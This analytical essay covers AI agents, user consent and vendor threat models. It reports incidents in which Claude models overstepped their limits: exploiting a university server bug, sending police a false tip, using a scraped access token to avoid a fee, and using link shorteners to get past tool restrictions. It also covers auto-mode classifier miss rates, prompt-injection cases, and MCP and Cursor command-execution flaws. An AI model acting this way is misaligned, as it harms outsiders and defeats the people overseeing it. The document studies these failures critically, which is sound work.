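On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides these actions into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

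The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

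The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. They still objected that Anthropic took more than two months to find it and tell them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

A list of prohibitions was a poor way to limit an agent that could choose its own tasks, because nobody can list everything such an agent shouldn't do on a random web page. The lack of a rule about forms hardly showed that Anthropic wanted Claude to give the police false information. Clearer instructions may not be enough, either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

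Other cases began with a task that somebody wanted done. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, while helping an Anthropic researcher with statistics, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

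From the researcher's side, the statistics project had no attacker, only an assistant trying too hard. The university could describe the same incident as a traditional attack, in which an outsider with no special rights exploited a bug and ran commands on its server. Whether an incident has an adversary can therefore depend on whose threat model is used. In either case, the researcher's instructions don't excuse Claude's method, because a user can't give an assistant permission to enter somebody else's computer.

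Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than those it reported in July and September. In those earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The incidents show a limit of judging an agent only by its instructions, because the attacks could fall within what the testers had asked for and still harm people who had not agreed to take part.

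After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. Those tests no longer endanger outsiders, but an assistant that has to order supplies or check a bank balance needs live internet access.

### How auto mode decides what the user authorised

Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of those decisions. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat what the user asked for as authorised and anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier has to look for evidence that the user authorised the particular action, because a connection between the action and the user's goal isn't enough.

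Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a repair, because it is a question. The classifier should also block the search for other credentials, because they may have been meant for another task.

Taken literally, the rule would stop Claude from doing almost anything, since a user who reports a bug rarely names the files Claude should read. Anthropic avoids this by letting low-risk actions through before they reach the classifier. Claude may read and search files freely and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes. Commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. Some default exceptions also allow routine steps, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

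In practice, auto mode is closer to agency law than the strict rule suggests. Like a mechanic who turns a socket without asking, the agent may take many incidental steps when they are easy to inspect or undo. Auto mode requires clearer evidence of consent when an action could destroy something, expose data or affect other people.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't win approval by claiming, for instance, that the user implicitly agreed earlier. When Claude delegates part of a job to a subagent, an agent working under it, the classifier checks the task before the handover. Otherwise the subagent would treat Claude's instruction as a user's request, and Claude could authorize actions the user hadn't approved just by delegating them.

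More than twenty default rules describe what the classifier should block. One covers running code copied from outside repositories, and another covers sending data to a service that the user never specified. Claude in LayerX's test and Antigravity in 0DIN's did essentially these things. Anthropic wrote the rules for Claude Code, not Claude Desktop, so they don't prove that it broke a promise to Desktop users. But they undermine the argument that a user who installs a command tool and turns off its prompts has authorised whatever the assistant then decides to run. Auto mode even suspends users' own rules that allow broad classes of commands, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

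### How often auto mode gets consent wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, tuned to block when in doubt, looks at each action, and a slower check reconsiders only what the quick one has flagged. Anthropic tested them on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real overeager actions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
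|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode therefore missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those might also be harder for the classifier to recognise. The figures also come from a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model.

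In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that the approval covered everything the action could affect.

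This is the problem of scope that philosophers of consent discuss, and it seems harder for the classifier than recognising a dangerous command. A force-push looks much the same in every session, but the meaning of "clean up" depends on the project and the people who share it. The slower check's results fit this explanation. It can reason at greater length about what the user meant, yet it allows more dangerous actions than the quick check, perhaps because a longer search for consent is more likely to find something that resembles it.

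Anthropic has tried changing the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a correction whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let Claude run without any checks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and it advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

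### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI addresses the same problem in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. Anthropic's classifier instead treats details the agent chose as unauthorised by default. In practice the two approaches would often lead to the same behaviour. Both would let an agent choose which files to read, and both should make it hesitate before deleting a colleague's branches.

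The Model Spec also ranks instructions. In the version summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and untrusted text. Between instructions of equal rank, an explicit one outranks an implied one. The ranking is clear when a web page contradicts the user. It helps less when she tells the assistant to "do what this says", because she has then given the page some of her authority, and the ranking doesn't specify how much.

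Giving explicit instructions priority could also mislead an agent. Suppose the bookkeeper says "delete the old client files", and everyone in her office knows that files from the last six years must be kept for tax purposes. If "old" means older than six years, her order doesn't conflict with that limit, but an agent might still treat the order as overriding it. An agent should use the unspoken context to work out what her order means before it asks which instruction ranks higher.

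OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the damage from a model's errors. For autonomous work, the Model Spec calls for an agreed scope of autonomy, including which side effects are acceptable. Such an agreement could have limited Claude Haiku to filling in forms without ever sending them. But the user would need a lot of foresight to set these terms, and users give vague instructions largely because they don't know in advance what the work will involve.

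### The cost of reading instructions too narrowly

An agent that did only what the user had spelled out would rarely delete the wrong branch, but it would also be of little use. Anthropic found this tradeoff when it gave the classifier only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Small differences in the error rate matter because agents take many steps. In a session with 500 harmless actions, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 42 of them at the measured rate, while the two checks together would block about two. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a single mistake leads to one extra attempt. Claude stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

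When Claude Code users have to approve actions by hand, they often set up blanket permissions for convenience, and some turn off permission checks altogether. If a company has its assistant interpret every instruction as narrowly as possible, it may push users towards settings that allow everything. It is better to ask only before actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else. Asking "your own copies, or everyone's?" before deleting branches takes a few seconds, and only the user knows the answer.

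This works only while the user is there to reply. If the bookkeeper leaves Claude Code to reconcile her accounts overnight in an automated session, repeated refusals end the session because nobody is there to ask. She may find the work half done the next morning because the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless step.

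## Do people know what they are approving?

Asking users to approve a risky step protects them only if they understand what they are approving. Software makers who treat a click as consent usually assume they do. Researchers have tested that assumption since the early days of smartphones, and in 2026 several groups tested it on people who supervise AI agents.

### Chrome's reasonable user

Chromium's developers have written that when someone reports that a website can make Chrome display something misleading, they often ask what a "reasonable and prudent" user would do. This user isn't a security expert, but pays attention to the security cues on the screen and tries to take basic precautions. The developers treat tricks that wouldn't fool this user as out of scope. They are interested in tricks that would lead the user to make a wrong security decision, or that attackers are already using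 on real people.

Chrome's developers don't count every click as a security decision. They generally don't consider it a security bug if a website tricks someone into downloading an unexpected file, because the decision that matters is whether to run it, and a downloaded file normally does nothing until somebody opens it. Some exceptionally dangerous file types can do harm unopened, and those are the only types for which Chrome warns about every download. A bookkeeper who tells Claude Code that she trusts a project folder may think she is doing something like downloading a file, but her answer lets the project's programs run.

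The developers also want to hear about prompts that people can accept by accident, for instance by holding down Enter when the prompt appears. By that standard, preselecting "trust" in a coding tool is poor design.

The reasonable user pays attention by definition, so a maker can't use that standard to estimate how many real users do. The maker needs evidence that people notice the prompt, understand it, and refuse when they should. A test of refusals must include both harmless and dangerous requests. If *h* is the share of harmless requests that people approve and *d* is the share of dangerous requests that they approve, *h* − *d* measures how well they tell the two apart. Someone who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero.

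### Phones and browsers

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 more in a coffee shop. The interviewees installed apps on their own phones, and the researchers hid their interest in security until the end. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Ten of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could assess didn't know the list existed.

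Few people understood the list either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three of their questions about permissions correctly. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers were at least partly right. But the interviewees also did badly on a simpler question, whether a familiar app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 got it right, no better than guessing. One woman correctly repeated the researchers' explanation of the text-message permission, but then still said her app couldn't send texts.

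Part of the difficulty is that people can't work out what an app is unable to do unless they know which permissions are missing from its list. Felt and colleagues concluded that users can't give informed consent if they don't realise the risks, and recommended that warnings describe possible harm instead of technical resources. They didn't consider the system a complete failure, because about a fifth of the interviewees knew about permissions, understood them fairly well and could warn others in their reviews. Those warnings might protect other users even if they didn't understand what they had agreed to.

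*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reached a more hopeful conclusion about web browsers. It analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed people during normal browsing. Users continued past only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or deceptive sites. For certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

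The different appearance of the two warnings doesn't explain the whole gap. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, whereas Chrome showed its warning on every visit. If someone turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning, the same behavior counts as continuing past half of the warnings in Firefox, once it saves her decision, and 90% of them in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely, which Akhawe and Felt estimated could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

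The placement of each browser's explanation gives better evidence that design affects behaviour. Chrome named the specific error in its main warning, and users continued past 82% of the warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the error in a second window, which users reached only after deciding to go on, and the type of error made little difference to whether they continued. Hardly anyone opened the links to further information in either browser.

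Browser warnings have an advantage over permission prompts because they appear only when the browser has found something suspicious. Android showed permissions for about 90% of apps, so most of the lists people saw gave them no reason to stop.

### People supervising AI agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

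The 34 people who had to approve each action separately allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the extra ones, so *h* − *d* was about 54 points, and they could evidently tell the two kinds apart. Not every approval of an extra action was a mistake. Someone who reads a clear description of an action she didn't request and says yes has consented to it. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

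Another group in the same experiment first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of them. Choosing "ask" didn't commit them to being strict, since they approved 67% of the extra actions when the assistant then asked. Yan can't say why this rate was higher than in the first group, partly because these people saw only the actions that the assistant had to ask about under their own rules.

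People in every group reported feeling in control, although their results differed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who programmed with an AI agent. They readily spotted faults that made a check fail, but were often highly confident even when they missed faults that produced no visible error. A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she understood what she accepted.

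Some requests are dangerous for reasons that the approval prompt doesn't show. Suppose the bookkeeper tells her agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so she sees no reason to refuse.

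*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of prompt, using this example and others like it. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmless requests approved (*h*) | Forbidden requests approved (*d*) | *h* − *d*, in points | Median time per decision |
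|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 37 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 47 | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 87.5% | 32.5% | 55 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 62 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, because its statistical interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused. They also saw far more bad requests than a real user would, which may have kept them alert.

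Better information takes longer to read. At these speeds, a person who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend 27 minutes reading the short descriptions and 55 minutes reading the most effective version. She might accept that for a few important actions, but probably not for every command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use might explain some of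 it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (48%) said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Because these answers are self-reported, they may overstate how carefully people review requests. But approving without close review can be sensible when the agent works in a sandbox where it can't do much damage.

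Human supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched agents use websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

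### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. Anthropic may be right, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because most requests are probably safe and people should approve those. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, rejecting all the dangerous ones instead of approving them would lower the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

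Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, but they may well reject some safe plans because they would prefer another way to do the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers said they stepped in when an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Plans are also easier to judge than single commands and interrupt people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that agents tend to use their most informative displays for the rarest approvals rather than for the individual commands that make up most daily use. Users may therefore get the least help with the prompts they see most often.

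According to Anthropic, 62% of users have reduced the number of prompts they see, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those are real decisions, but they cover commands that the user hasn't seen yet.

### The 1,053 testers

To see how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

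Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

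The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They stopped only 6, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Blocking a command whenever either the check or a tester objected would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic measured only the response to dangerous commands here, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain its score. There is no matching figure for how often the testers approved harmless commands. If we use the 97% approval rate from real use instead, *h* − *d* is about 11 points, much worse than Hossain and colleagues found with their simplest prompt. The comparison is rough because the people and the requests were different.

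The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. Akhawe and Felt cite one in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. But Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The true figure for people at work might therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be far higher to match the automated check.

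Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check didn't get worse. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw one late may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

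### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade them again for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

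These sessions have the realism that the experiment lacked, but people chose which mode to use. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have used it for safer jobs.

The share of flagged sessions that are seriously harmful also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the share is 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented nothing. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged.

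Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions could also have gone ahead under a rule that the user had set earlier, without anyone misreading a prompt. The comparison modestly supports auto mode, but it provides less evidence than the experiment about whether people understood a particular request.

Anthropic published all these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The outside studies support the general conclusion, although none found people doing as badly as Anthropic's testers.

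### What follows for consent

A prudent person has limited attention and uses it where experience suggests she needs to. If nearly all the prompts she sees are harmless, she learns not to read them. A defender of Chrome's standard could still say that the 910 testers who approved a clearly dangerous command weren't being prudent. That would be fair to say of one person who ignored one clear warning, but it is less fair when almost everyone fails, especially professionals who may have answered dozens of prompts that day.

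According to Dougherty, what a person permits depends on the evidence about how to interpret her behaviour. Anthropic has measured how rarely people stop a dangerous command, so it knows that a click approving a command is weak evidence of an informed decision. That makes it harder to claim that a user who accepts Claude Code's trust dialog has consented to everything the project starts. Anthropic's experiment didn't test that dialog, however, and people may read a question more carefully if they see it once per folder instead of a hundred times a day. Even a careful reader can't learn from the dialog which programs will start.

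Approvals can still be useful. Yan's participants distinguished fairly well between actions when the prompt described them plainly, and programmers would probably have approved most of the commands they approve without reading even if they had read them. A bookkeeper who sees that a report contains individual invoices and still sends it to the auditor can't later claim that she never agreed to share them.

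The automated check may protect the bookkeeper much better than approving each command herself, but when it lets a dangerous command through, she hasn't approved that command. At most, she has agreed to rely on the check. Since August 2026, people on Anthropic's individual and team plans who had never chosen a permission mode have started new sessions in auto mode after seeing a notice, so many of them may not have agreed even to that.

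## Who carries the risks that a vendor leaves outside its threat model?

When a vendor leaves an attack outside its threat model, somebody else has to prevent the attack or bear the loss. This can work well, as when Chrome's developers responded to Spectre by leaving some attacks to the makers of processors and operating systems, who control those layers and employ engineers to defend them. It worked badly when Anyscale left customers to protect Ray from strangers on the network, because many customers exposed Ray to the Internet anyway. An exclusion is easiest to justify if the people who inherit the risk know about it and can manage it with reasonable effort. Two disputes in 2026, one about MCP and one about the code editor Cursor, were largely about whether the people who inherited the risk could manage it.

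### How MCP starts a local server

An application that uses an MCP server on the same computer usually starts the server itself. It passes a command to a software development kit, a library of code for the protocol. The kit runs the command and communicates with the new program through stdio (standard input and output), a channel for passing text between programs.

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security called this arrangement a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit will run any command. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application gets an error message, but only after the command has run. The kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and other languages all work this way.

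This is harmless when the command comes from the computer's owner, who could have typed it anyway, but dangerous when an application accepts the command from someone else. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm runs an AI research tool on an office server, and the tool has a web page for adding MCP servers. Anyone who can open that page can run commands on the firm's server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX Security first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a tool with this kind of setting.

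The firm then looked for other applications with the same weakness. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts them by how an attacker gets a command in:

| How the attacker supplies the command | Products and their CVE entries | Fixes that OX Security lists |
|---|---|---|
| Through a settings page or request that accepts any command | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449) | LiteLLM and Bisheng patched |
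| By getting around a filter on commands | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) | Upsonic added a warning |
| Through prompt injection in a coding assistant | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) | None |
| By requesting an option that the web page hides | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) | DocsGPT patched |

OX Security ran commands on six companies' live services, found more than 7,000 vulnerable servers on the public Internet, and estimated that there could be up to 200,000 in total, according to its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. The 150 million downloads are a poor measure of how many people were in danger, because one developer can download a library many times and most uses never take a command from a stranger.

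Software makers were slow to fix the flaws. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that makers had patched more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but OX Security's summary of ten CVE entries shows patches for only three. The makers of LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge a report that strangers could take over LangFlow servers without logging in. OX Security had found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public Internet, although its makers designed it for local use.

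Windsurf was the only coding assistant to get a CVE. A hostile web page could make it add a new MCP server to its own settings and start that server immediately. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim in its demonstration first copied a prompt from the attacker's site. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked the user for at least one approval before changing the settings, even if the user couldn't see what would change. Their makers didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the user had approved the edit.

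### Why Anthropic left the protocol alone

OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem in MCP itself. Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behaviour "expected". OX also says Anthropic considers this way of starting servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the commands they pass. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on the record.

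Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which sets the project's rules for security reports, gives a fuller argument. The kits don't protect an application from a malicious server it has started, or the server from a malicious application. The server could already run code because the application launched it, and the application already controlled the server. This is the same comparison that Raymond Chen makes, but it doesn't cover a stranger who types a command into a public web page.

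Anthropic's best technical argument, as VentureBeat presents it, is that filtering commands would either break stdio or move the attack one layer down. Flowise's developers, for example, allowed only a few commands and removed special characters, but OX Security still got through by hiding a command in the options of a permitted program. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critic's blog post, treats this as proof that developers can't handle the responsibility Anthropic gives them. But OX Security also wanted Anthropic to build a list of permitted commands into the kits, and an attacker might get around that list in much the same way.

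Two of the firm's other proposals don't depend on recognising dangerous commands. One would have developers define the permitted servers in advance and let users choose only from those. The other would make the kit refuse to run a command unless the developer had set an option with "unsafe" in its name. That option wouldn't stop an attack, and the makers of coding assistants would probably set it permanently because their users need to add their own servers. But someone building a web page for the first time would have to type the word "unsafe" into their own code. Anthropic instead changed its security guidance to recommend caution with stdio, but developers will see that warning only if they look for it.

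The CVE Program's rule on shared features supports Anthropic's position. An application can start servers safely if it sets its commands in advance, so each faulty application should get its own CVE entry, as has happened so far.

### Who could have prevented it?

The protocol's developers can't tell where a command came from, because the kit receives only the text. But one change to a kit can reach every application built on it, so they are the right people to make the dangerous choice hard to miss. They can also set rules for application makers. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed such a rule for applications that install local servers with one click, and the project has adopted it. These applications must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it.

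Application makers know whether a command came from the computer's owner, a paying customer or a stranger, so they should have the main duty to check it. The clearest case is DocsGPT, whose web page offered only network connections to MCP servers, although the code behind the page still accepted stdio from anyone who altered the request. Neither Anthropic nor DocsGPT's users had any way of knowing about that leftover option.

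Some makers rejected OX Security's reports because their products run commands inside a sandbox, away from other customers' data. OX Security agreed that this protects customers, but replied that attackers could still use the computers for free, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. A maker that pays for those computers is entitled to take that risk, since nobody else bears the loss.

Developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are responsible for what their servers do with the access they receive. The MCP project warns that a server connecting users to another company's service can become a confused deputy and help an attacker get access that the user never properly approved. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX Security found security shortcomings when it analysed more than 15,000 MCP servers.

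Marketplaces could catch some of the dangerous servers submitted to them, but nine of the 11 that OX Security tested accepted a malicious trial server without review. GitHub's registry blocked it, according to the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, so checking submissions is at least possible.

The remaining risk falls to the user. OX Security advises people to install servers only from official directories, run them in a sandbox and watch what their assistants do. A company with a security team can follow all this advice. The bookkeeper can choose a reputable directory, but she is unlikely to build a sandbox or recognise a suspicious command. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve malicious commands despite the warnings, and Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests that most users would approve them.

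More of the security work may be moving to developers and users. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the major revision of MCP released on 28 July 2026 shifts enforcement from the protocol to the people who build and run things with it. Kale, who builds such systems for companies, warns that unless they adapt, they will inherit attacks that their network security tools can't detect.

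### Cursor and the program in the folder

The Cursor dispute concerned a much simpler bug. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it searched several places for Git, including the project folder itself. If an attacker had put a program with Git's name there, Cursor ran it without asking the user. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Cursor kept opening new calculators for as long as the project stayed open.

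Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the timeline. Mindgard reported the bug on 15 December 2025 and heard nothing until a month later, when Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed. Mindgard reported the bug again through HackerOne, which runs the programme. HackerOne closed the report as out of scope the next day, but reopened it within hours after Mindgard objected and staff reproduced the bug. HackerOne passed the details to Cursor by 20 January. Mindgard then repeatedly asked for updates, got no answer from Cursor, and published the full details on 14 July 2026.

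Cursor responded in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* that it follows a "shared responsibility model", under which customers decide which repositories, MCP servers and tools to bring into Cursor, and Cursor gives them controls for managing that trust. Problems that depend on malicious material already in a project generally fall outside its bounty programme.

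Under "shared responsibility", a common phrase in cloud computing, a provider might protect its buildings and machines while customers look after their own passwords and settings. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts the principle but argues that it works only if the software shows customers the decisions they are expected to make. Cursor's users saw no prompt, whereas in TrustFall the user had at least accepted a trust dialog. Cursor offered Workspace Trust, but it was off by default, and switching it on disabled the AI features in untrusted projects. Mindgard also said Cursor hadn't shown that the setting would block this bug.

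Mindgard's strongest argument was that the makers of Git Credential Manager Core, GitPython, Git LFS and two graphical tools for Git had already fixed versions of the same bug. Someone had demonstrated one of them with a renamed calculator program. The usual fix is to run Git only from a trusted location and not look for it in the project folder. These precedents don't bind Cursor, but they are good evidence of what programmers expect when they open a folder and of how much work a fix takes.

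Cursor fixed the bug. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports that the company had addressed it on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard's published log comes from a test on 30 April, so it doesn't contradict that date. The customer complained that Cursor had issued no advisory, CVE or changelog entry, and that most companies' security reviews won't accept a news article instead. Cursor later confirmed on the forum that it now finds Git through a checked location and that on Windows it no longer searches the opened folder for programs. It also called the criticism of its communication fair.

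The CVE entry came from another company, VulnCheck, whose *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) appeared on 17 July and rated the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

Cursor's argument about shared responsibility was weak here. Customers could have opened unfamiliar projects only in disposable environments, but few would have known they needed to. Cursor could protect all of them by changing how it searched for one program, and hardly anyone would miss the old behaviour.

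### The vendors' case

Vendors need to exclude some attacks from their threat models. A code editor has to run programs that come with a project, because programmers test their work by running it. If Cursor had to guarantee that no hostile project could harm anyone, it would have to remove many of the features people use. An MCP kit that couldn't start an unfamiliar program would be useless to a developer who had just written a new server.

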